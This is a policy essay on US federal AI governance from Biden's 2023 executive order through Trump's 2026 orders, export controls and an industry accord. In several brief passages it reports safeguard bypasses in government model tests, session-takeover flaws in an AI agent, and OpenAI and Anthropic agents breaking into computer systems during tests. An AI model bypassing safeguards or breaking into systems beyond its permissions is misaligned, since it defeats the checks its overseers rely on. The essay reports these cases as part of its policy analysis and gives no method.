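The whistleblower bill that John mentioned is the clearest example of Green-Lowe's strategy. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with three other Republicans and three Democrats, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Four Republican senators were willing to sponsor an AI safety measure within months of Trump repealing Biden's order. But Grassley has championed whistleblowers for decades, and the bill would put very little burden on AI companies, so its sponsorship is weaker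 evidence of whether Republicans would have sponsored compulsory safety reports.

Bipartisan bills are also slow. Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working regulations until October 2027, 29 months later. If Biden had asked Congress for such a bill in October 2023 instead of signing the order, the same schedule would have produced rules around March 2026. Under the order, the Commerce Department sent its first survey to companies within three months. Waiting for Congress might have reduced Republican hostility to AI safety somewhat, but the government would have had no compulsory reports for more than two years, and Congress might never have passed a law.

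By early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI models, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The proposals had little Republican support. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, had one Republican backer. Democrats wrote the other two, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

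None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, unlike Trahan's original bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Obernolte's support for that bill suggests that winning Republican sponsors in 2026 depended more on federal control over state laws than on distance from Biden. Democrats will run the House from January and can bring such bills to a vote without Republican sponsors, but the bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

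## What the order left behind in federal agencies

Shortly before the 2024 election, Brookings (2024) predicted that much of Executive Order 14110 might survive a repeal, because federal agencies were already doing the work and could continue without the order. This is the main argument that the order was worthwhile despite its short life. Good tests of the argument are what happened to the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates the most capable models, and to the rules for agencies' own use of AI.

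### An institute that the order did not mention

Vice President Harris announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST. The institute does not appear in the order's text, though people often credit the order with creating it. Much of the institute's early work came from the testing guidelines that Biden requested from NIST in the order.

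The Commerce Department could have founded the AI Safety Institute without the order, and Britain launched a similar body the same week. Biden's administration would therefore probably have set up some kind of testing body in late 2023 even under a narrower order, and quite possibly with no order at all. Without an order, though, the institute would have had fewer assignments and a weaker claim to other agencies' help.

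The institute had no legal power over companies and relied on their consent. On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Unlike the reporting rule, these agreements let government staff do the testing. Both companies had already promised in July 2023 to have outside experts test their models, so they might well have accepted government testers without the order.

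In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. The American testers usually succeeded in getting the model to answer requests it should have refused. The two institutes did the tests before Anthropic released the model in October, but they could not have stopped the release.

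The clearest practical benefit came after Trump revoked the order. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another trick to take over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI might eventually have found the flaws itself, but their discovery is a better sign of the institute's value than the number of agreements it signed.

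### From safety institute to CAISI

In early 2025 the institute's survival was in doubt. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. That month, Lawfare described a plan to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation, when the government can easily fire new staff. Axios reported that the cuts might "gut" the institute.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes as a rebranding. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, a complaint similar to the one Trump had made about AI and censorship in Cedar Rapids. But he kept the institute's basic method of signing voluntary agreements with companies and testing their models. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such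 as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI also began publishing evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that, when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It evaluated a newer DeepSeek model in May 2026. This work gave Republicans a reason to value the center, just as rivalry with China had given them a reason to keep Biden's orders on investment and personal data.

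The budget request is better evidence of the administration's attitude than the new name. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The administration wanted CAISI to lead American testing of commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, to analyze Chinese models and to assess the state of AI progress. Congress had not approved the increase by mid-June 2026.

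CAISI is still small for that job. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $11 million would support 44 people and leave nothing for computing. For 2026, Congress had set aside at most $10 million to expand NIST's AI work through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. Representative Jay Obernolte thought CAISI probably needed close to $100 million a year. Obernolte raised the subject at a hearing in January 2026, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

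The center also has no statute, so a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or shrink it. Obernolte has sponsored legislation to write it into law, and the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) includes a section on it near the start.

In June 2026 the press reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. That month Trump also assigned other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that its findings help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

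Budd's letter is stronger evidence of the center's value than praise from Biden's former officials, because a Republican had no partisan reason to defend something Biden's administration created. But he defended the center mostly as a help to American industry. Its Biden-era supporters had also wanted it to be a public check on American companies, and that work would suffer most if the center stopped publishing.

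### Two memoranda on the government's own AI

On 28 March 2024, Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, issued M-24-10, an OMB memorandum on agencies' own use of AI with the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It required safeguards for AI that could affect people's safety or rights, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum had a different tone but kept most of the structure.

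| | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | One in each agency | The same, with more stress on promoting AI |
| Inventories of AI uses | Published every year, with details of risks, including unfair outcomes | Published every year |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
| Main risk practices | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation and monitoring | Impact assessment, testing before use, independent review and monitoring, with an exemption for small pilots |
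| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| AI that does not comply | The agency must stop using it, unless it has a waiver or extension | The agency must stop using it, unless it has a waiver |
| Waivers | Allowed if a practice would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical work; summaries published | The same |
| Equity | Agencies test for disparities between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | No separate equity tests; general duty to mitigate unlawful discrimination |

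Both memoranda set almost word for word the same test for granting a waiver. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) presents the publication of waivers as new, but Young had already required it. The article is right on the larger point that OMB kept the earlier system.

When Trump's officials could edit Biden's policy line by line, they kept most of the risk management and removed the equity language. Young had told chief AI officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in how their agencies governed AI, and agencies to check whether a system worked less well for some demographic groups. Vought dropped both instructions. He kept general protections for civil rights, and agencies must still describe any data about legally protected groups where relevant. The removals fit the Republican platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas."

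OMB would eventually have issued some such memorandum without Biden's order. Vought notes that the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed at the end of his first term, required one. But the act gave OMB 270 days, and OMB missed that deadline by two and a half years. Biden's order set a new deadline of 150 days, and OMB issued M-24-10 on the last day. The order therefore mainly got an overdue memorandum issued and made it more demanding than it might otherwise have been.

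The inventories have a similar history. They began with Trump's Executive Order 13960, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. Stanford HAI found that year that roughly half of agencies or more had not filed an inventory. Others filed poor ones. Sorelle Friedler, writing for Brookings, noted that the Justice Department listed only four uses of AI in 2023 and left out facial recognition, although government auditors had found that the department used it extensively. In M-24-10, the Biden administration asked for more detail about the riskiest uses.

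### Officers with two jobs

Chief AI officers are more a product of the order than the inventories are. Trump's 2020 order had asked agencies to name officials responsible for AI, but Biden's gave those officials a title, wider duties and a council. Congress might have done the same without the order. In July 2023, Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, had introduced a bill to create chief AI officers.

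RegLab, a research group at Stanford Law School, examined how 266 agencies had carried out the requirement to name a chief AI officer by October 2024. Among the 35 largest, 94% had publicly named one, but only 30% of all the agencies had. Of the 80 officers RegLab found, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer. Only one agency had hired somebody from outside government. For most agencies, the order added a duty to an existing job but brought in little new expertise.

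The budgets were also modest. About two thirds of agencies did not ask Congress for money specifically for AI in 2025. Those that did requested $270,000 on average to run the officer's office, enough for one or two employees. The Defense Department was an exception, requesting $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer. The post's low cost at most agencies may partly explain why Vought kept it.

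Agencies took the paperwork more seriously than before. Stanford RegLab found that 86% of large agencies had filed either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement that they did not use AI. Only 12% of agencies had published the plans that Trump required in 2019. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trump, because the 2019 plans covered agencies' powers to regulate AI and the study counted a different set of agencies for them. But the gap is large enough to suggest that White House attention made a difference.

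Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 37 mentioned a committee to oversee AI, but only 14 specified safeguards for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Nine explained how those safeguards worked.

The Trump administration said the officers would be "change agents and AI advocates" and would no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy" (White House, 2025). *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports a similar change in the council. It had 17 members under Biden, from fields such as science, health, law and budgeting, and nine under Trump, with more from cybersecurity and operations.

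They also report that 89% of Trump's council members had come from government jobs, compared with 19% of Biden's. That difference is probably exaggerated, because they used the job each Biden member held before joining the council but the current job of each Trump member. The figures also fit poorly with Stanford RegLab's finding that almost all of Biden's chief AI officers came from inside government, though some council members were not chief AI officers.

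The surviving rules now cover much more activity. Denford and colleagues counted 961 federal AI contracts in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026. If agencies follow the risk practices, M-25-21 could protect more people than M-24-10 did, despite being weaker. But agencies can still avoid the practices through waivers or by interpreting the categories narrowly, which Friedler also worried about under M-24-10.

### The hiring drive

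Biden also used the order to start a "National AI Talent Surge". He told agencies to recruit AI specialists faster, and the government made it easier to pay them more and to share lists of candidates. The White House reported 250 hires by October 2024. The task force in charge planned to add more than 500 by September 2025, which fits its April 2024 projection of 750 in total.

Few of the new employees seem to have stayed. Angelica Quirarte, who helped recruit about 250 of them, estimated in April 2025 that about 10%, or some 25 people, were still in government (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). Her estimate may be too low, since it is one person's guess and she had resigned 23 days into Trump's term. But several other former officials also told Bennett that most of the group had gone.

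The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led, dismissed thousands of employees who were on probation or fixed terms, as people hired in 2024 often were. The recruits lost their jobs because of these cuts, not because Trump revoked the order. DOGE also took over the U.S. Digital Service, the White House's technology team, and the administration closed a similar office called 18F. Both offices dated from Obama's presidency.

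The cuts went far beyond AI. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000 people, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that the administration attributed most of the government's losses to causes other than layoffs. Many of those who left disagree, saying they quit under threat of dismissal or because of toxic workplaces. Either way, the loss of Biden's AI specialists is not evidence of a backlash against his order, because the government would also have lost them under a narrower order with the same hiring drive.

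Agencies were already looking for AI skills before the drive began. Brookings found that only about a quarter of the federal job listings that specifically asked for AI skills date from 2024 or later. Biden's order probably sped up hiring that agencies would have done anyway. While they were in government, the recruits looked for ways to shorten waits for Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. Some of that work may have survived, but it was hardly the lasting expertise the order's defenders had hoped for.

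Trump's administration soon sought staff with similar experience. In M-25-21, Vought told agencies to recruit people who had designed and deployed AI, and by early 2026 the government was running a new recruitment program for technologists. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's national AI office under Biden, told Bennett that the dismissals had made recruiting harder because many people would now "think twice" about working in government.

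### Counting finished tasks

Supporters often defend the order by citing how many of its tasks agencies completed. The counts vary widely, mostly because they cover different tasks and rely on different evidence.

| Source | Tasks examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 90 days after signing | 21 that the White House reported as complete | 11 confirmed |
| Stanford HAI, 180 days after signing | 69 that the White House reported as complete | 49 confirmed |
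| Government Accountability Office (GAO), June 2024 | 13 on managing AI and hiring specialists | All 13 complete |
| Brookings, citing the White House's own report, late 2024 | All 150 | All complete |

Stanford HAI used only public information, so its lower figures may leave out tasks that agencies finished without publishing proof. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, could examine internal documents and interview officials. But the order contained more than 100 tasks, and GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) covers only tasks that were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables, which were probably among the easiest to finish.

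The claim that agencies completed all 150 of the order's tasks is hard to accept. Courtney Radsch made it in the Brookings collection and attributed it to the administration's own report card. According to GAO, some deadlines fell as late as 540 days after the signing, in April 2025. Agencies may have completed everything due by the first anniversary, but they are unlikely to have also finished every task with a later deadline or none.

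Even an accurate count would not show whether the order improved anything. Several of the tasks GAO checked only required officials to consider an action, so an agency could complete one without changing anything. For example, one agency had to "consider" allowing special appointments for AI staff, and a government board had to consider giving priority to AI projects. GAO also counted a framework for approving new cloud technology as fully complete, although the General Services Administration issued it in June 2024, about five months late.

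The hiring drive shows the problem most clearly. GAO correctly recorded that agencies had made recruitment plans, reviewed pay and set up a task force, but less than a year later most of their recruits were gone.

Counting completed tasks can also make the order look less useful than it was, because the count leaves out work that agencies did beyond their assignments. Biden asked the Treasury Department for a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. Aaron Klein of Brookings observed that Treasury also helped bring financial regulators together for a two-day meeting on AI and asked banks and the public about AI's risks. Some of those regulators were independent and outside the order's reach.

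A better measure of M-24-10 would be how many risky systems agencies fixed or stopped using because of it, but nobody appears to have published a reliable count. The memorandum's risk practices became compulsory on 1 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office, so there was little time to measure their effect.

### Was it worth issuing?

Ben Buchanan defends Biden's policy by arguing that it built institutions for later administrations, and the AI Safety Institute is the best evidence for his argument. Trump's administration kept the institute, asked for more money for it and relied on its evaluations of Chinese models. The institute had also gained experience with AI companies' models before those models became much better at hacking.

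But some achievements that supporters credit to the order predate it. In 2024, Brookings listed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among them, yet NIST published the framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order. The companies' voluntary commitments also predate the order. NIST did write a companion to the framework for generative AI in response to the order, but it could have done so without the order.

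*Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*, a sympathetic paper from the labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute, calls the Biden administration's work on AI and jobs "just a first step" and admits that much of the federal progress "is now being undone". Agencies' guidance for employers was easy to abandon because no statute backed it and few people in the new administration supported it.

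Critics on the left doubted that the order had done enough. Radsch thought that it did little about the market power of the largest technology companies and that voluntary promises had proved insufficient. Nicol Turner Lee, who had defended the order before Congress, warned in 2024 that its civil rights provisions lacked enforcement and that Congress needed to put its safeguards into law. Congress did not, and what happened to the equity tests in M-24-10 supports her warning.

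An article in Pirate Wires, a technology publication, argues that Biden's AI officials put safety first, took too long to plan for American leadership, and still insist they were right. Yet it lists persuading AI companies to let the government test their models among the administration's highlights. Trump's officials also found this part of Biden's policy the most useful.

The parts that lasted support having some policy more than they support this particular order, because a narrower policy could have kept nearly all of them and given Republicans less to attack. The institute's agreements did not depend on the Defense Production Act, and a short order on the government's own use of AI could easily have included chief AI officers and inventories.

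The equity tests are the main exception, since a narrower order would probably have left them out. Agencies had to run them for four months, from 1 December 2024 until Vought withdrew M-24-10 on 3 April 2025. People who thought the tests essential could reasonably have wanted Biden to try, but he gained very little from them compared with the opposition they helped create.

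## The Trump administration's 2026 orders on advanced AI

On 2 June 2026, sixteen months after he revoked Executive Order 14110, Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Like the narrower order that Biden could have signed in 2023, it dealt with security, left out civil rights and workers, and required nothing of companies. Several of Trump's allies in the technology industry still tried to stop it.

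### Mythos and the change of policy

When Trump signed his order on "barriers to American AI innovation" in January 2025, he asked his AI adviser, David Sacks, "That should take us to the forefront, right?" Sacks answered, "Absolutely," according to The Information. The administration kept to the order's approach for more than a year.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but limited its release because hackers could have used the model against critical infrastructure. The Information described fears among banking executives and intelligence agencies. The banks' worries may help explain why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became a leading supporter of a government response. The Week's *AI* also attributes the response to foreign governments, which had begun writing their own AI rules, and to Sacks's departure from his White House post in March. Mythos was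 probably the most important of the three causes, since the order that followed was mostly about hacking.

The administration first expanded the pre-release testing it had inherited. On 5 May CAISI, the government's testing center, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST (2026) explained that developers often gave the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure dangerous abilities directly. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

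Some officials wanted to go much further. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the White House was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) objected on 8 May that compulsory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. Lyons was writing for the American Enterprise Institute, where Gary Schmitt had criticized Biden's use of the Defense Production Act (DPA), so the institute's writers were willing to make this kind of complaint about a Republican administration too.

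### The draft and the phone calls

The draft that reached Trump later in May was milder than those early plans. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy. Most of it directed agencies to protect their own computer systems. The disputed part, section 3, directed them to design a voluntary process in which a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model" and, if so, let the government review it for up to 90 days before release. The draft stated that nothing in the section authorized compulsory licensing.

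Trump invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk publicly denied having pressed the administration to shelve the order, PYMNTS reported, so his role is less certain than Sacks's. Semafor found that the critics had sympathizers at the National Economic Council and on Vice President JD Vance's staff, and that OpenAI supported the order.

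Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary system could become a licensing requirement, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump made the last point to reporters, saying he did not want "to get in the way of" America's lead. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

Others had more practical doubts. Neil Chilson, who had testified against Biden's reporting rule, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, which raised the question of whether CAISI had enough staff to review them all. Someone in the industry asked Axios why the Treasury Department should lead on software vulnerabilities when CISA and NIST normally did, and wondered whether companies under review could still share a model with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

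### The order of 2 June

PBS reported that Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, without a ceremony. The main change cut the maximum length of the review from 90 days to 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted the clause on licensing from the May draft, although Defense One (2026) presented it as another change.

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sacks "won the battle" over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed". Quartz reported that he called the order "a game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". If he meant it, he had objected mainly to the delay rather than to any government role. But he may have been presenting a defeat as a success.

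Many Democrats criticized the order as too weak. Steve Bannon, who had wanted mandatory testing, welcomed having "a structure and a process" on paper, as quoted in The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) differs from Biden's order in almost every feature that critics had attacked.

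| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Eight policy areas, about 150 tasks | Cybersecurity and frontier models, nine main instructions |
| Legal basis | The president's general powers, with the DPA for the reporting rule | The president's general powers |
| What developers must do | Report on training, security and safety tests | Nothing; they may offer access to their models |
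| Models covered | Mostly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that the National Security Agency (NSA) designates after a classified test of hacking ability |
| Agencies in charge of frontier models | Commerce Department, including NIST | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with NIST consulted |
| Government review before release | None | Up to 30 days |
| Framing | Safety, rights and innovation | National security and American leadership |
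| Licensing | Creates none | Creates none, and states that section 3 does not authorize any |

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry". The contrast is accurate for the reporting rule but not for the rest of Biden's policy, which also relied on voluntary testing. Scientific American made the opposite mistake when it described Biden's push for safety as voluntary too, leaving out the reporting rule.

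Trump's order asks for more than Biden's in one respect, because it seeks access to the models themselves rather than the results of tests that companies had run. The request is also easier to meet than most news reports suggested, because the 30 days of access are counted back from the date when a company plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, rather than from its public release. A company that already launches its models in stages might lose little time.

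Trump's order also selects models by directly testing their hacking ability, rather than by computing power as Biden's did. This addresses the complaint, made by critics from Gavin Newsom to the Center for Data Innovation, that computing power is a poor measure of danger. But a company could work out for itself whether it had passed Biden's threshold, whereas under Trump's order it has to ask the NSA, whose benchmark is classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a "significant institutional choice" to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI, and thought the voluntary terms could become expectations that companies could not ignore.

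The order does not mention CAISI, the part of Biden's policy that had survived best. Trump required the agencies in charge only to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. Frazier and Rozenshtein still saw the process as an extension of CAISI's testing agreements, with a coordinating role added. Trump had therefore kept voluntary testing of models before release, but given most of the authority over it to security and finance agencies.

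The licensing clause begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so it only stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a license, and does not prevent them from restricting a model under some other law.

### Export controls ten days later

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. The controls followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive to Bessent, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's technology.

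The next company affected was OpenAI, which on 26 June released its GPT-5.6 model to about 20 government-approved partners instead of the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was acting at the government's request. The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July, though White House officials insisted they had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

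Also on 26 June, the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that by 10 July both companies' latest models had received "nods from the government before wide release".

Sacks had warned in May that voluntary review would turn into licensing, and within five weeks companies were waiting for official permission. But the Commerce Department used export controls, which the June order does not mention and which officials could have used without it, so the order did not cause the wait in the way Sacks had feared. The Biden administration had also planned export controls on model weights, in the chip rule that Trump dropped in 2025, though those would not have kept a model from American customers.

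The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the order's process had become voluntary in name only, since every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. The left-leaning think tank was a political opponent of the administration, and the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, including its threat to use the DPA, makes it hard to know how other companies would have fared if they had refused a request. But Altman's later behavior supports the argument. Asked about a government review of OpenAI's Astra model in early September, he told Axios (2026) that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it".

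### Complaints that Biden's approach had been better

Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico in late June that Trump's case-by-case restrictions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web. One called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". An adviser to several laboratories said companies feared the government would punish them if they pressed for clearer rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarizing the same Politico story, reported that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation.

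The comparison is plausible, since keeping a finished model off the market for even two weeks costs far more than the paperwork required by Biden's reporting rule. But the executives spoke anonymously and had an interest in making their current troubles look unusual. They may also judge Biden's rule more kindly now that it is gone.

The people complaining were also not necessarily those who had attacked Biden's order. The complaints came from companies at the frontier, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had never campaigned openly against that order. The Next Web presents the story as regret among donors who had paid for deregulation, but it does not quote Marc Andreessen or Ben Horowitz. The episode shows that Biden's rule was light compared with what followed, and the companies subject to it had probably always known it was light.

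Saif Khan, who had helped run Biden's policy and defended the reporting rule before Congress, told Politico that the administration's earlier dismissal of AI risks had left it with "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". He called its decisions "opaque, almost vibes-based". He exaggerated in describing an "almost complete moratorium" on releases, since OpenAI made its model generally available less than two weeks later. But Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, partly agreed with him. Ball considered the government's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought it had probably overreacted.

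Axios reported a more specific version of Khan's complaint, which was that companies and officials had no common scale for judging the severity of weaknesses like the one Amazon reported. One person familiar with the dispute thought a scale might have prevented the export controls. Under Biden's order, companies would have been reporting this kind of test result since 2024. Two years of these reports might have given officials a better idea of what was normal, although the order did not guarantee that they would agree on a scale.

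The government still had some expertise at CAISI, which had tested Anthropic's models since 2024, but the Cato Institute's Kevin Frazier told Axios that the administration had "sidelined" the center. Axios also cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, that CAISI needed $84 million a year, several times its budget, to carry out its duties under Trump's own plan. The expertise that Biden's officials had hoped to leave behind therefore provided limited help in the first real emergency.

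Most of the industry wanted predictable rules but disagreed about what they should be. Investors and executives told Axios that they preferred published rules to case-by-case decisions about access. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky expected investors to value AI companies less highly if the government could delay their best products. By August, according to a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), OpenAI wanted a federal law that would replace state ones. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Google proposed an independent, industry-backed body to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia warned against early limits on open models.

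### A testing framework that nobody could read

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to Washington to review it. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so only the invited companies would know the details.

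Officials had announced the day before that the framework was complete, but the companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, according to 高. The administration told them that it would not test open-weight models for now. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were leading the work together, with no one person in charge. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the meeting to ask what standards it was using and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

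The secrecy revived an old complaint. Andreessen and others had argued that Biden's rules would protect large companies from small ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same charge against Trump's framework and reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. The charge is more convincing this time because Biden's threshold was public, whereas small companies cannot prepare for standards that only their larger rivals have seen. But many small developers build on open models, which the framework does not cover.

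The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### An accord and a new name for AI

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest AI and technology companies at the White House and announced a "Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to keep internal controls that make their systems behave as intended, to fix problems promptly and to work with outside auditors. They also promised to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic agents had done during tests that summer. Trump said that a board would oversee safety but did not name its members.

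The commitment is "morally binding", which in practice means it has no penalties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can choose their own auditors and do not have to publish what the auditors find. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported for Nextgov that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

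Biden had used the same method in July 2023 to obtain voluntary promises from the companies. Trump's accord went further by asking for regular auditors. Musk and Zuckerberg attended the September meeting, four months after they reportedly helped stop the May draft. Zuckerberg defended the accord as a way to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy.

The executive order that Trump signed the same day was mostly about terminology. It made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A definition could eventually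 affect which systems a rule covers, but the order did not change how the government tests models.

### Breadth, compulsion and party

The June order left out most of what critics had disliked about Biden's, and the reaction to it suggests what each group had objected to. The breadth of Biden's order seems to have mattered little to opponents in the technology industry, since Sacks fought a draft that contained nothing about discrimination, unions or immigration. It seems to have mattered more to Republican politicians. No prominent Republican appears to have accused the June order of promoting left-wing ideas, and Bannon's allies wanted it to be stronger. However, Republicans would have hesitated to accuse Trump of promoting such ideas whatever the order contained.

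Making the process voluntary also won little new support. Sacks and Chilson had doubts about a voluntary system, and the companies that accepted it had mostly tolerated Biden's compulsory rule. The change mattered mainly to people with legal objections to compulsion, such as Senator Mike Rounds.

Party affected what opponents could achieve. They could make the same arguments about licensing and China against both orders, but the arguments succeeded only against Biden's, which was eventually revoked in full. Opponents of Trump's order got a twelve-day delay and a review period shortened by 60 days. Trump had no predecessor to repudiate this time, and his own treasury secretary wanted the policy.

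But AI had also changed between the two orders. In October 2023 officials were preparing for dangers they expected from future models. By May 2026 Anthropic had a model that alarmed banks and intelligence agencies. A Republican president might have refused to sign the June order in 2023, and some Republicans might have accepted it from Biden in 2026.

Trump was president for fifteen months before Anthropic announced Mythos, with many of the same advisers he had when he signed the June order. In that time he kept CAISI's voluntary tests but did not ask for a formal review of new models. The change of party was therefore not enough to produce the June order, and the new capabilities were probably necessary. A narrow security order from Biden would have had to survive those fifteen months under a president who did not yet see much need for it.
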